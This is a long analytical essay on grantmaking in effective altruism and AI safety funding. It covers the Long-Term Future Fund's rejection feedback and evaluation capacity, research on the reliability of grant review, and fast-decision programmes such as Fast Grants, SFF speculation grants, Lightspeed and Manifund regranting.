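Reasons about the applicant personally are much more damaging in public, where future employers and funders can read them, but even in private they are painful to receive and awkward to write. When readers suggested short phrases such as "not enough expertise on the topic", one commenter replied that it was hard to say such things without sounding insulting. An insulted applicant might complain about the grantmaker to everyone for years. Careful wording reduces this risk but takes time, so even a three-sentence message can take long to write.

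Applicants can also get angry about private messages and publish them. But silence causes resentment too. The person who described TripleByte's system observed that rejected applicants invent their own explanations, and that most of the ones he had heard in effective altruism were very cynical. Even an imperfect explanation from the funder can be more accurate than these.

Zhang also worried that other funders would copy a published verdict even though the LTFF's choices were highly subjective. If several funders refuse a project because the first one did, a single mistake could lead to several rejections. This is a good argument against publication but a weak one against giving the reasons to the applicant, who can decide whether to share them. The same is true of his concern that public criticism would discourage promising people from applying.

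Donors can also be misled when a fund doesn't share its rejections. Several donors told one of Zhang's colleagues that they had backed a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could act faster. In some of these cases, the LTFF had already turned the project down. A reader proposed giving applicants the reasons for a rejection so that other funders could ask them about it. When funders had asked the reader such questions, the reader had told them the earlier funder's criticisms and which ones seemed fair. This would work best for honest disagreements about a project, since an applicant rejected for faking data would be unlikely to mention it.

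The risk that applicants will overreact applies mainly to private feedback. An adviser to EA Funds, who also worked on the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, explained that a refusal often rests on several small doubts, none of them decisive. An applicant who hears about one may fix it and expect a grant. She had seen applicants respond to feedback by taking their projects in directions that were not especially good. A former government grantmaker replied that applicants who hear nothing will change their plans at random or give up, which could be worse for those who came close. The adviser agreed that neither she nor Zhang had shown how often feedback misleads people. She thought feedback was most useful when an applicant had narrowly missed and the funder could name a change that would probably lead to approval.

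### What applicants lose

The founder of EA Romania, a national effective altruism group, made the opposing case in *Grantmakers should give more feedback*. At a 2022 conference in London, the founder went to the EA Infrastructure Fund's office hours to ask about a rejected application and found many others there with the same complaint. The fund gave no feedback by default and one sentence to applicants who asked, according to the founder. The founder argued that this made people feel disrespected, and worried most about the leaders of national groups, whose experience could affect a whole local movement, but acknowledged that those who complained might not be typical.

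A commenter on the essay argued, more practically, that applicants who hear only "no" cannot tell whether they were close to success. They therefore do not know when to give up, how seriously to plan for something else, or whether to adjust the proposal slightly or start again. An EA Funds manager said in the same discussion that in 2023 the LTFF had funded about 196 of 911 applications and the EA Infrastructure Fund about 121 of 492. These figures show applicants that rejection is common, but not how close a particular proposal came.

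One entrepreneur said that EA Funds had rejected his proposals about four times without feedback, after he had spent perhaps 50 hours on them. He intended to apply again. He said that if he knew the reason, he might improve the application or decide not to send it, and either would save the fund more time than it would spend writing a one-minute note. A stranger then gave him a harsh critique, saying that his pitch mentioned no relevant experience and showed no sign that an adviser had reviewed it. The entrepreneur thanked the stranger but replied that the critique was based on a forum post he had written in about 30 minutes, and that his full pitch covered these points.

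The case of EA Romania's founder illustrates the problem with advising rejected applicants to ask other people for feedback. Outsiders may not have read the application, and they rarely know what the funder wanted. Several people recommended asking friends, local group leaders or experts at conferences, but others replied that most applicants know nobody who understands how grantmakers think. The founder did not know how they think either, although he led a national group.

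Evaluators who have properly assessed an application already have most of what they need to explain their decision. The LTFF's managers, for instance, already wrote up the proposals they assessed. The former government grantmaker argued that a fund with good records could summarise them for applicants, and that a fund without good records would struggle to learn from its mistakes. The EA Funds adviser replied that managers' notes often needed a lot of work before they could be sent out. That is a fair objection to sharing the notes themselves, but a manager should usually be able to extract the main reason for the decision from them.

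Telling applicants where they ranked can take even less work. One applicant remembered that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, when rejecting a proposal, said it was not in the top few percent of rejected proposals and so would not receive detailed feedback. The fund already ranked its applications, so this took no extra work. The applicant abandoned the project in that form and later thought this had been the right decision. Another commenter pointed to Innovate UK, a British government agency that funds business research. Up to five anonymous assessors score each proposal there, and all applicants, successful or not, receive the scores and comments.

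Explanations also let applicants correct errors in the evaluation. Ought, an AI research organisation, reportedly gave feedback to job candidates partly so they could point out anything it had missed. To an overworked grantmaker, though, such replies can feel like demands to reopen the decision. The EA Funds adviser disliked having to persuade people fully before they would accept a refusal.

### What three sentences would cost

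One reader of *Grantmakers should give more feedback* asked both sides to estimate how much feedback was worth and how long it would take. The time can be estimated from the LTFF's workload in early 2023, when it received 90 applications a month. If it refused 70 percent of them, as it did in the year to March 2023, its managers would have had 63 refusals to explain each month. They would have had 260 working hours a month between them if their time added up to 1.5 full-time jobs.

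| Time spent on each refusal | Hours a month | Share of managers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds, to tick a prepared reason | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 10 minutes, to write three sentences | 10.5 | 4% |
| 30 minutes, with careful wording and a colleague's check | 31.5 | 12% |
| 75 minutes, for detailed feedback | 79 | 30% |

The ten-minute figure assumes that the manager already knows the reason and that nobody replies. If a third of the recipients wrote back and each answer took 20 minutes, the managers would need another seven hours a month. Feedback would also take a larger share of the managers' time if they worked less than 1.5 full-time equivalents in total. By Bergal's estimates, six managers would work at least 18 hours a week in total. At that minimum, writing three sentences per refusal would take 13 percent of their time.

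Even the 10.5 hours would matter to a fund that is already behind. At 2.9 hours per application, managers could otherwise decide three or four applications a month in that time, so the backlog would grow by about 22 over six months. But explanations might also save work. If a repeat application takes the average 2.9 hours to evaluate, ten-minute explanations save about as much time as they take when one recipient in 17 decides not to send another hopeless proposal. The saving would be smaller if the managers could desk-reject most of these repeat applications, and encouraging explanations might prompt more people to reapply.

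The Centre for Effective Altruism's online team has given more feedback to job applicants who got further in its hiring process. In *Benefits of being rejected from CEA's Online Team*, a hiring manager describes giving only a general category to people rejected at the first stage, one or two paragraphs to those who complete a work trial, and about a page to finalists. If the LTFF had ticked a prepared reason for each desk rejection and written three sentences to each of the 40 or so other applicants it rejected each month, the work would have taken about seven hours a month.

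These estimates support Zhang on detailed feedback, which would have taken a large share of the managers' time, but do not justify waiting for three times the capacity before giving brief reasons. Tripling the managers' hours would have added 520 a month, about 50 times what three sentences per refusal required. Anger, awkwardness and confidential sources are better explanations for the lack of brief reasons than a shortage of hours.

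### Current practice

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the most explicit policy. In guidance updated in March 2026, SFF says it gives feedback only to applicants recommended for funding in its main rounds. It also declines to advise people on where else to apply.

Yet SFF asks its evaluators to write some positive or negative feedback for the organisations they evaluate. If the March guidance still applies, the fund collects comments on unsuccessful applications and does not pass them on. In that case, the evaluators have already spent time writing the comments, and sharing them would take little work beyond checking for confidential or hurtful remarks.

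The comments may be less reliable than applicants assume. An evaluator in SFF's 2026 round wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that he had probably read no application in full, and that evaluators often used AI summaries instead. So an applicant might rewrite a proposal in response to a criticism that the original had already answered. SFF also brings in new evaluators each year, partly to give people who reapply a fresh hearing, so one year's comments may be a poor guide to what the next year's evaluators will want.

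EA Funds tells people on its page *Get funding for your high-impact project* that they can apply in less than an hour. Short applications limit what applicants lose if they are rejected, but leave more room for misunderstanding. In *Hamp's Shortform*, Hamp described receiving a generic rejection for a small community-building grant, in an email that also asked for feedback on EA Funds' service.

The EA Funds manager who supplied the 2023 totals was optimistic that the platform could soon offer some general feedback that took little effort, through a new dashboard it had built with Manifund. The manager called this a prediction rather than a commitment, and doubted that automated messages would make applicants feel more valued. The LTFF also published fictionalised examples of grants just above and below its funding bar. These showed applicants roughly what standard they had to meet without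 identifying anyone, but applicants still had to guess how their own proposals compared.

*David Kristoffersson's Quick takes* proposed that AI safety funders who cannot give individual feedback should share statistics with applicants. A fund that recorded a main reason for each refusal could publish the totals with almost no extra work. If applicants knew, for instance, that half of all refusals were due to doubts about the applicant's experience, they could better decide what to strengthen.

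Organisations that run AI safety fellowships face the same problem with larger numbers of beginners. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reviews their rejection letters and offers templates. The person who wrote most of the letter used by Constellation, an AI safety research centre, replied that the review had suggested some improvements and asked for more suggestions.

Better templates may not be enough if funders gain little from using them. A job applicant responding to *Rethinking application feedback* argued that organisations benefit from attracting many candidates and choosing very selectively, while the candidates spend most of the time and money and suffer most of the distress. This is partly true of grants too. Fund managers can see how long they spend writing explanations, but not how long rejected applicants spend guessing why they were turned down.

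EA Funds has promised more openness at the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund plans to publish quarterly reports with statistics on its grants and representative accounts of what it funded and why. It suggests that grantees will also benefit from hearing what usually goes wrong with similar projects. In its launch announcement, the fund did not commit to giving reasons to applicants it rejects.

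## 2023: did part-time evaluation make decisions worse?

The delays of 2023 are well documented, but it is much harder to tell whether the managers' lack of time also led the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to choose worse grants. Bergal had no particular reason to think it did. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she named several grants she considered great, including those to Manifold Markets, a prediction-market site, and AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. These grants show that the fund could find excellent projects, but they are little help in judging its average grant or the good projects it turned down.

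### Kagan's criticism

On 3 August 2023, Rebecca Kagan, who had recently left the fund, commented on Bergal's post. She agreed with much of it, but said that in her experience managers had very little time, training or guidance, and a fair amount of power.

Kagan thought hurried managers relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so applicants they had heard of were much more likely to get money. The fund easily found effective altruists and members of the overlapping rationalist community, but was much less likely to notice promising people outside those circles. She had seen the same problem elsewhere in effective altruism and thought lack of time made it particularly severe at the LTFF.

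She also thought the managers avoided ambitious grants because a new organisation with a large budget, or a project with an unfamiliar plan, takes a long time to evaluate. They therefore tended to fund individuals and relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion of a person or organisation. Kagan had left because of other work, but chose not to return because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with so little supervision.

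Kagan's account is compatible with Bergal's, because Bergal was asking whether the fund's grants had got worse, while Kagan was describing a bias that could have existed for years. Such a bias is hard to see in a list of grants because the harm is in the projects the fund never supported.

Managers who are short of time can end up favouring known applicants without meaning to. If vetting a stranger takes five hours and vetting someone trusted colleagues know takes one, a manager with ten hours can vet two strangers or ten familiar applicants. Another manager confirmed that people inside the community, or with recognisable credentials, often took far less time to evaluate, and worried that too much insularity would harm the community in the long run.

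Kagan's complaint about large organisations is weaker, because the fund had partly chosen to leave them to others. Habryka had said in 2020 that the fund's quick evaluation method suited only small grants. The deference to Open Philanthropy is harder to defend. In its October 2023 advertisement for a chair, the Long-Term Future Fund listed giving the field some independence from Open Philanthropy among its successes, and relying on Open Philanthropy's opinions reduces that independence.

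### Outside evaluations

Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF to donors in November 2023 but found that the fund needed to record its reasons for grants more often and in more detail. It attributed both this weakness and the slow replies mainly to the fund's difficulty expanding capacity as applications grew. Giving What We Can spent only about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, including planning and correspondence, and the LTFF had not been set up for this kind of scrutiny.

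Giving What We Can also compared the LTFF with a fund run by Longview, which advises large donors. Townsend (2023) found in *Evaluation report* that Longview made fewer and larger grants and could spend more time on each. For one technical grant, its staff consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and the project's previous funder, examined the details themselves and planned how to follow up. But Longview's investigations varied in thoroughness and, unlike the LTFF, it had no fixed funding bar or standard measure of a grant's value.

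Townsend concluded that the LTFF's procedures had more room for improvement than Longview's, but he did not think this meant Longview's grants achieved more per dollar. He could not find a justifiable way to compare their results, so Giving What We Can planned to split its own fund for this area equally between the two. Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest, since it had started Longview's fund in 2022 and managed its communications. The comparison still gives Kagan some support, because the evaluators saw a difference in care and linked it to the time available for each grant.

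### Expertise against available hours

Kagan proposed hiring people with more time and less expertise. She thought a fair number of people could do the job well with enough time and support, though she admitted she had never done the fund's hiring. Bergal was less hopeful because of her experience with weaker recruits.

In the discussion under her post, Bergal said such evaluators sometimes rejected proposals she thought were really good and sometimes missed problems that made a proposal quite bad. She often could not tell from a short summary whether either had happened, so she had to do extra reading when she worked with them.

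The need to check evaluators' work can slow a fund down even as it adds staff. Suppose a chair has 20 hours a month for checking other people's decisions. If checking a trusted colleague's summary takes ten minutes, the chair can approve or correct 120 decisions a month. If the chair doubts the summary and has to read the application too, each check takes 40 minutes and the limit falls to 30. New evaluators who need this much checking will mostly add to the chair's backlog.

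Joel Becker, who made grants from a budget provided by the platform Manifund, questioned whether the fund needed so much expertise. He argued that if proposals near the funding bar are about equally valuable, choosing the wrong one does little harm, so the fund could recruit managers from a larger pool. Bergal agreed in theory. She was confident that weaker managers would make worse grants by her standards, but did not know how much worse, or whether faster decisions would make up for it.

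Parikh disagreed with Becker's premise. He thought quite a few grants that looked marginal to some managers looked harmful to others, particularly the more experienced ones. The fund had tried hiring people it was less excited about, and the results made him less keen to recruit others who barely met its standard, but keener to create junior posts and add people who could manage junior staff.

Becker also pointed out that the FTX Future Fund and Manifund seemed to have found part-time grantmakers easily. The Future Fund was rumoured to have had between 100 and 200, and Manifund had 16. But another reader had heard from someone at Manifund that finding volunteers was easier than getting them to make any grants. The LTFF also needed steadier hours from its grantmakers than a regranting programme does.

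### Could junior staff decide the safer grants?

On 8 August, Becker suggested a way to use junior evaluators without sending every case to a senior one. The fund would train the juniors especially in how projects can do harm. A junior would assess each application and rate its risk of harm. A senior colleague would check any decision to fund a project above a set risk level, and the junior could approve grants below that level alone. Becker added that a fund more worried about missing great projects could reverse the arrangement.

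Nobody replied to the proposal in that discussion, but the earlier comments suggest two difficulties. If experienced managers see dangers that others miss, as Parikh believed, a junior evaluator may rate a dangerous project as safe, and no one will check it. Becker's training was meant to prevent this. He had noticed from running selection for a competitive programme that his early decisions entirely missed considerations he later thought very important. But training would take senior people's time at first, and the LTFF might have had to repeat it often because its turnover was high.

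The other difficulty is that senior managers do not check rejections in Becker's basic version. At the LTFF's workload in early 2023, junior evaluators would have wanted to approve roughly 27 applications a month. If they rated a third of these as risky, senior managers would have had nine to check. Checking the rejections as well would have added 63. If the best grants are many times more valuable than ordinary ones, wrongly rejecting a project could be the worst mistake. But checking every rejection would use up most of the time the scheme saved.

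SoGive's small grants programme, which divided the work in a similar way, gave feedback to every applicant. Its senior staff seldom wanted to overturn a junior colleague's rejection, which suggests that junior staff can handle many rejections on their own. But if the senior staff saw mainly their junior colleagues' notes, they may have repeated those colleagues' mistakes.

Bergal had considered a more modest change, with several senior managers sharing the checking of junior evaluations. The total amount of checking would have stayed the same, but one busy chair would no longer have delayed all of it. Parikh was pleased with the EA Infrastructure Fund's assistant managers but described the platform's wider experience with junior managers as mixed.

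### The case for practitioners

Parikh made the fullest defence of part-time evaluators in August 2026, when he announced that the LTFF would close. By then, other funders were preparing to spend billions of dollars on AI safety, and many people were calling for more grantmakers. Parikh did not think evaluators' hours were the main obstacle to spending that money well. He cared more about whether the field could notice and act on important considerations that others had overlooked.

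Parikh doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop such views. A full-time grantmaker mostly reads proposals and talks to applicants, while a researcher or the head of an organisation learns directly which problems matter and which methods fail. The LTFF had relied on practitioners for this reason. Parikh was speaking for himself, and he gave other reasons for closing the fund.

His argument applies best to unusual or ambitious projects, where the evaluator's view of the whole field could change the decision. He conceded that dedicated staff were very useful for getting through small grants, which were most of what the LTFF did, and for coordinating with the people who handled payments.

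A fund can also consult experts without having them evaluate every application. One reader of Bergal's post suggested paid managers with less specialist knowledge, who could consult a pool of experts, each for at most two hours a week. Longview already relied on outside advisers in this way. But a manager still has to know whom to ask and how far to trust the answer, and one who asks only friends will reproduce the problem Kagan described.

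### Do most grants deserve long study?

In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, Linchuan Zhang, writing under his forum name, Linch (2022), argued that the shortage of hours mattered less than it seemed. He divided proposals into good, bad and marginal ones, and thought a fund should approve the good ones and reject the bad ones without long study. Further work could be worthwhile if a marginal proposal might do great good or great harm. More often, he thought, a marginal proposal would have little effect either way, and hours of study would show only that it was slightly above or below the bar.

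Zhang also thought further study could rarely settle the question. He accepted that an extra hour of study might improve the use of thousands of dollars. But, as with detailed feedback, he thought the hour was usually better spent finding exceptional projects or persuading capable people to start them. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* similarly advises new grantmakers to concentrate on opportunities many times better than their funding bar.

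The LTFF's managers seem to have worked broadly this way. In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a manager guessed that they made explicit numerical estimates of a project's value for only 5 to 20 percent of grants. A manager who handled many similar proposals might not need to redo the calculation for each one.

Zhang's argument depends on evaluators sorting proposals correctly after a quick look. If Parikh was right that experienced managers often saw harm in grants that others thought merely marginal, some of the proposals Zhang would have decided quickly needed a second reader. Zhang acknowledged that his advice assumed a competent grantmaker. He thought an incompetent one would gain little from working more slowly, and would learn more from senior colleagues and from studying how past grants had turned out.

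### What research on grant review suggests

Studies of government science funders give some idea of how reliable such judgements are. *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (Cole, Cole and Simon, 1981) sent new reviewers 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already decided on, half of which it had funded. The new reviewers' scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, whereas tossing a coin would have reversed half.

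Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found even less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 proposals. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal were no more alike than scores for different proposals. But the NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the experiment left out the weak proposals on which reviewers would probably have agreed.

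Reviewers agree more when proposals vary widely in quality. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke (2011) repeatedly resampled the scores that Australian panel members had given to 2,705 proposals. About 61 percent of the proposals failed every time, 9 percent succeeded every time, and the remaining 29 percent succeeded in some resamplings and failed in others. This partly supports Zhang, because it suggests that reviewers can safely reject many proposals. They are less reliable at choosing which ones to fund, since only 255 of the 620 funded proposals succeeded in every resampling.

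Richard Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, resampled reviews from a competition for postdoctoral fellowships and found that decisions became more consistent as the number of reviewers rose to about five, after which adding more made little difference. Chance most affected the outcomes of applications in the middle of the ranking.

The Spearman–Brown formula shows why the first few extra reviewers increase reliability the most. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between proposals. If one reviewer's score has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* independent scores has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.3, the reliability is 0.46 with two reviewers and 0.68 with five.

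The LTFF had moved in the other direction, from five scores per proposal to one evaluation and a look by the chair. The formula probably overestimates what the fund lost, because the five scores were not independent, as four of the managers voted after seeing the fifth's proposed score. Still, the research gives more reason to worry about the smaller number of votes than about the short time each manager spent reading.

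There is less evidence on whether longer reading helps. *Using simplified peer review processes to fund research* (Danielle Herbert and colleagues, 2015) compared Australia's official process, in which 12-person panels read applications of about 100 pages, with two simpler ones. Across 72 proposals, two reviewers who separately read only nine pages reached the official result 74 percent of the time. A panel of seven, which also saw the applicants' track records, matched it 72 percent of the time. If each process funded one proposal in five, both figures would be only slightly above the 68 percent agreement expected by chance. The study suggests that using two reviewers instead of a panel of seven made little difference, but it cannot show which process chose better research.

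Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tested whether experts or impartial outsiders make better evaluators. She found that NIH reviewers were better informed about proposals close to their own work, but also more biased, and that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. This supports both Parikh's preference for practitioners and Kagan's worry about them, and it suggests that a fund would lose useful knowledge by excluding everyone with ties to a subject.

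All these studies concern academic research, where reviewers mostly judge detailed written plans. The LTFF's managers relied more on references and interviews. Zhang said the managers usually agreed about the best grants, partly because the fund had chosen people who reasoned in similar ways. Such people can also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of good judgement than agreement among people who reason differently.

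### Missing evidence on the LTFF's decisions

The most systematic public review of the LTFF's results covers grants from before applications grew. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) examined 23 grants worth $803,650 after the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere judged that six had done better than expected, five had done about as well as expected, three had fallen short of his hopes, and three had failed. He found too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36 percent of the money. Depending on how those six turned out, between 48 and 74 percent of the grants met or exceeded expectations.

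Sempere made quick searches of public information and contacted few people, so he may have missed unpublished work. He found the success rate disappointing at first, but thought it might be right for a fund that takes large risks in the hope of a few big successes. Grantees with prior experience of the kind of work they proposed seemed to have done significantly better. That is a good reason to look at applicants' track records, but not to favour people the managers already know, since a stranger can have a strong record too.

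In 2024 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum highlighted a later $100,000 grant for a video game about the difficulty of switching off an AI system. Almost two years after the fund approved the grant, the critic could find no sign of the game. Habryka, who had evaluated the proposal, agreed that the grant looked bad in hindsight. He pointed out that most young projects of this kind fail, and that money had been unusually plentiful when he approved it. One failure is weak evidence about a fund that expects many of its grants to fail, but the fund had published no recent figures to put the case in context.

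The fund had some of the information it needed to evaluate past grants. Parikh said that grantees sent in progress reports every six months. The fund had also paid for some work on evaluating past grants, but he was unhappy with the results and wanted to find a better method. Habryka said that publishing more reviews of past grants would be one of his top priorities if he had more time. The lack of time is therefore part of the reason nobody can say how much it affected the fund's decisions.

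To answer Kagan, the fund would have to compare the success rates of known and unknown applicants with similar records, and find out what happened to the people it rejected. Even a complete review of grantees would not be enough. The fund also has not published a test in which managers scored the same applications independently, although a reader suggested one to Zhang in 2022. Zhang guessed that LTFF managers would rate the fund's 2021 and 2022 grants as better value than Open Philanthropy's, and that Open Philanthropy's staff would think the opposite.

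## Programmes that promised decisions in days

While the median applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) waited 29 days to hear back, other funders began offering AI safety projects an answer within a week or two. Most saved time by letting one person approve a grant. Some also shortened the application form or kept the grants small.

### Fast Grants

The best-known model for these programmes, Fast Grants, came from medicine. Stiffman (2023), in *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*, traces it to a call in March 2020 between Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen. They worried that the US National Institutes of Health was moving too slowly on COVID-19. With Collison's brother they raised more than $50 million, and by January 2022 they had given all of it to more than 260 projects, in grants of $10,000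 to $500,000. The first round of grants went out in 48 hours and later rounds took up to two weeks, whereas applicants to the National Institutes of Health typically wait hundreds of days.

Scientists could fill in the Fast Grants form in about 30 minutes, and 20 biomedical researchers reviewed the applications, according to The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*. *Quick Grants for Scientists* reports that these reviewers were volunteers and that each proposal went to just one of them. Like the LTFF until 2021, Fast Grants relied on unpaid people with demanding jobs, and it still answered in days.

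Fast Grants could decide within days partly because its reviewers had much less to assess. Applicants had to lead a research group at an academic institution and already be working on something that could help with the pandemic within six months. A university had therefore vetted every applicant, and the reviewer only had to judge whether more money would help. An LTFF manager often had to find out who the applicant was and whether the whole plan made sense. Fast Grants also asked for its volunteers' time during an emergency, when people will put other work aside, whereas the LTFF needed its managers' time every week for years.

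The founders later surveyed recipients, and Cowen reported the results in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). Of those surveyed, 64 percent said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32 percent said it had sped the work up by a few months. One grant went to SalivaDirect, a spit test from Yale that could not get timely money from Yale's own public health school. Recipients have reasons to speak well of a funder, and the survey had no comparison group. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Stiffman that efforts to improve science funding have generally been well intentioned, but with little good evidence that they worked.

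Fast Grants came before the growth in applications that slowed the LTFF.

### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) created its speculation grants for projects that cannot wait for a decision in its main rounds. In those rounds, evaluators discuss and revise their valuations before software divides the money. One applicant from Manifund waited about five months for a decision, and remembered waits of two to three months in earlier years.

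The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives individual volunteers, whom it calls speculators, personal budgets for urgent requests. When SFF announced the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum, it had about 20 speculators with a combined $10 million, up from $4 million at the start. By February 2025, there were about 40 with a combined $20 million, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. Any speculator can approve a grant alone, though SFF expects them to tell the others.

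An applicant can in principle get a grant a week after asking, but SFF sets no deadline. A speculator may hold a request until two weeks after the next round closes, to see who else has applied. The applicant also saves no effort, because SFF still requires the full application for its main round.

The speculators' budgets rise or fall with the main round's later verdict on their grants. Suppose a speculator with $200,000 approves $10,000 for a small research project. The budget drops at once to $190,000. In the next main round, SFF's evaluators put a value on that $10,000, using a scale on which the most valuable dollar of the round counts as $1. If the speculator is also an evaluator in that round, SFF leaves out that person's numbers. Tallinn, who pays for the programme, then chooses a total sum for refilling all the speculators' budgets, and SFF shares it out in proportion to the value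 of their grants:

new budget = old budget − grant + value of grant × (total refill ÷ total value of all the grants)

If Tallinn sets the refill at three times the total value, as in SFF's example, each speculator gets back three times the value of the grant.

| Value the evaluators put on the $10,000 | Refill | Speculator's new budget |
|---|---|---|
| $6,600 | $19,800 | $209,800 |
| $3,333 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
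| $1,000 | $3,000 | $193,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $190,000 |

At this multiple, a speculator breaks even on a grant worth only a third as much per dollar as the round's best grant. If Tallinn only matched the total value, even a perfect grant would at most restore the budget. The speculator never owns any of the money and gains only a larger say in future grants.

The applicant keeps the $10,000 whatever the evaluators decide. If they recommend $25,000 for the project, SFF adds $15,000. If they recommend $4,000, SFF adds nothing.

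The evaluators therefore review a speculation grant only after it has been paid. Their judgement can reduce the budget of a speculator who chose badly, but it cannot stop the grant. In the round for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed 12 organisations that had already received speculation grants, together worth about $3.7 million. The evaluators' recommendation was higher than the speculation grant for three of them, equal for two and lower for seven.

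Some of those seven were about to get money from elsewhere, which may have lowered the evaluators' numbers. But four were still recommended less than a speculator had given them, even after adding the recommendations from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme, and the Future of Life Institute, another donor in the round. The largest gap was at the training programme SERI MATS, which had received $885,000 and was later recommended about $346,000. The speculator may still have been right, since the evaluators were dividing a limited budget and may have misjudged the programme themselves. But the average speculation grant was about $300,000, which is a lot of money for one volunteer to approve, and SFF had given up the prior check while still making large grants.

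A reader of the forum announcement warned that the refill formula could reward speculators for funding harmful projects. A project might have a 10 percent chance of looking better than everything else in the next round, but be harmful on balance because it could go disastrously wrong. If the evaluators cannot assign it a negative value, a speculator who funds it risks only the sum granted and might win most of the refill. The reader also pointed to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the most optimistic member of a group to act when any member can act alone. If each of 20 speculators independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving the same harmful project, the chance that at least one would approve it would be 64 percent, rising to 87 percent with 40 speculators. Notifying the other speculators helps only if one of them objects before the money is sent.

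Anyone can apply, but some applicants will find it easier to get a speculator's attention. SFF's page names 18 of the roughly 40 speculators and gives email addresses for six. By 2025, an applicant also needed one of these grants to be guaranteed consideration in the main round.

### Lightspeed Grants

Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who had helped design the speculation grants, opened Lightspeed Grants in June 2023, two months before Bergal published her reflections on the LTFF. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation he runs, administered it, and Tallinn was the main donor. Habryka had made grants for both the LTFF and SFF, and thought it was possible to do better. He wrote that existing funders could take months to reply, often without any contact in the meantime, and that organisers of a small experiment could face weeks or months of uncertainty. Lightspeed was therefore partly a response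 to the LTFF's delays.

He thought applicants could finish the form in one to two hours and held weekly calls for people likely to agonise over it. One reader doubted the estimate because working out the tax on a grant might by itself take longer. Applicants could request between $5,000 and $5 million. The deadline was 6 July, and applicants could expect an answer around the start of August, no more than 60 days after the form opened. Those with urgent requests could also ask for a venture grant and hear within 14 days. Lightspeed used SFF's speculators for the venture grants, and they paid for these out of their existing budgets.

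The programme received about 600 requests totalling roughly $150 million, against a planned budget of $5 million. More than 200 of the applicants had asked to be considered for a venture grant. Habryka thought $15 million to $20 million of the requests met the standard he had used at the LTFF and SFF, which was more than the planned budget could cover however fast the evaluators worked.

By the Survival and Flourishing Fund's count, Lightspeed eventually recommended $9.62 million for 95 projects, in two instalments of about $5.7 million and $3.9 million. Twenty-seven of the projects got nothing in the first instalment, which fits Habryka's later recollection that extra money had led him to reverse some rejections. One recipient was the LTFF itself, with $197,659.

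The programme came close to its deadlines but did not meet all of them. One applicant who asked for a fast answer got it within a week, but was still waiting for the money two months later. On 29 July, Habryka told everyone who had chosen both a venture grant and the main round that venture granting was over and that they would probably get a final decision on 14 August. He later remembered answering every venture grant request within two weeks, but if the July email was the first answer some of these applicants received, they had waited at least 23 days.

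In the main round, most rejections went out on time, but most approvals were late. Habryka explained in August that he had allowed the donors a week to decide how much to give and which evaluators to trust with it, and that three weeks would have been more realistic. Tallinn was busy and hard to reach. The number of applications had also caused administrative mistakes, and the evaluators needed about four more days to redo some of their numbers. While applicants waited, Habryka offered to tell them their chances of approval, which were above 95 percent for some, and to advance money to venture grantees who needed it.

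JJ Hepburn, who had shut down his organisation AISS after a long wait for funding, discussed this with Habryka in the comments on *Uncommon career advice*. Hepburn thought it unwise to name a programme after what its competitors were failing at, since the name raised expectations that the programme could hardly meet. He also found SFF's method, the S-Process, a strange choice for a fast programme. As far as he knew, nobody had run it quickly, and one missing number could hold up the calculation.

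Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood both programmes. He said venture and speculation grants let many people each act alone, and that he knew of no faster way to decide on a grant. He thought Lightspeed had generally kept to its timetable or overrun only slightly.

Habryka and Hepburn were describing different halves of the programme. A venture grant could be very fast, as Habryka said, but Hepburn's description fits the main round well. The software could not divide the money until every evaluator had finished and the donors had named their amounts, so one busy donor delayed everyone whose project was likely to get money.

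Hepburn nevertheless thought Lightspeed was very good overall and wanted it to run again. It had given applicants a date and managed the delay well, which mattered more to him than the number of days. He would rather expect a decision in 90 days and get it in 85 than expect it in 30 and get it in 35.

Money was the main reason Lightspeed did not return. Five evaluators had received honorariums of $20,000, and the round had taken about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it Habryka's own. That is more than two hours of staff time for each of the 600 requests, not counting the evaluators' time. The LTFF's managers had about three hours in total for each application. Habryka thought Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to continue, or roughly 5 percent of what the round gave away, but Open Philanthropy had told him it would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong. FTX was also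 suing Lightcone at the time, which he said did not combine well with distributing millions of dollars. He was still interested in reviving the programme but unsure whether he could sustain it.

### Manifund's regranting

Manifund started regranting in the summer of 2023. The FTX Future Fund had used the same method the year before and had aimed to decide on regrants within 72 hours. Manifund began with about $2 million and 14 regrantors, who each had a budget of $50,000 to $400,000. One regrantor decides on each grant and publishes an explanation. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal and charitable, and send the money.

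Manifund wrote in its review of 2023 that FTX's collapse had made waits for grants especially long and that its own team had suffered from them. So Manifund too was responding to delay, though it blamed the state of funding in general, whereas Linchuan Zhang had singled out the LTFF.

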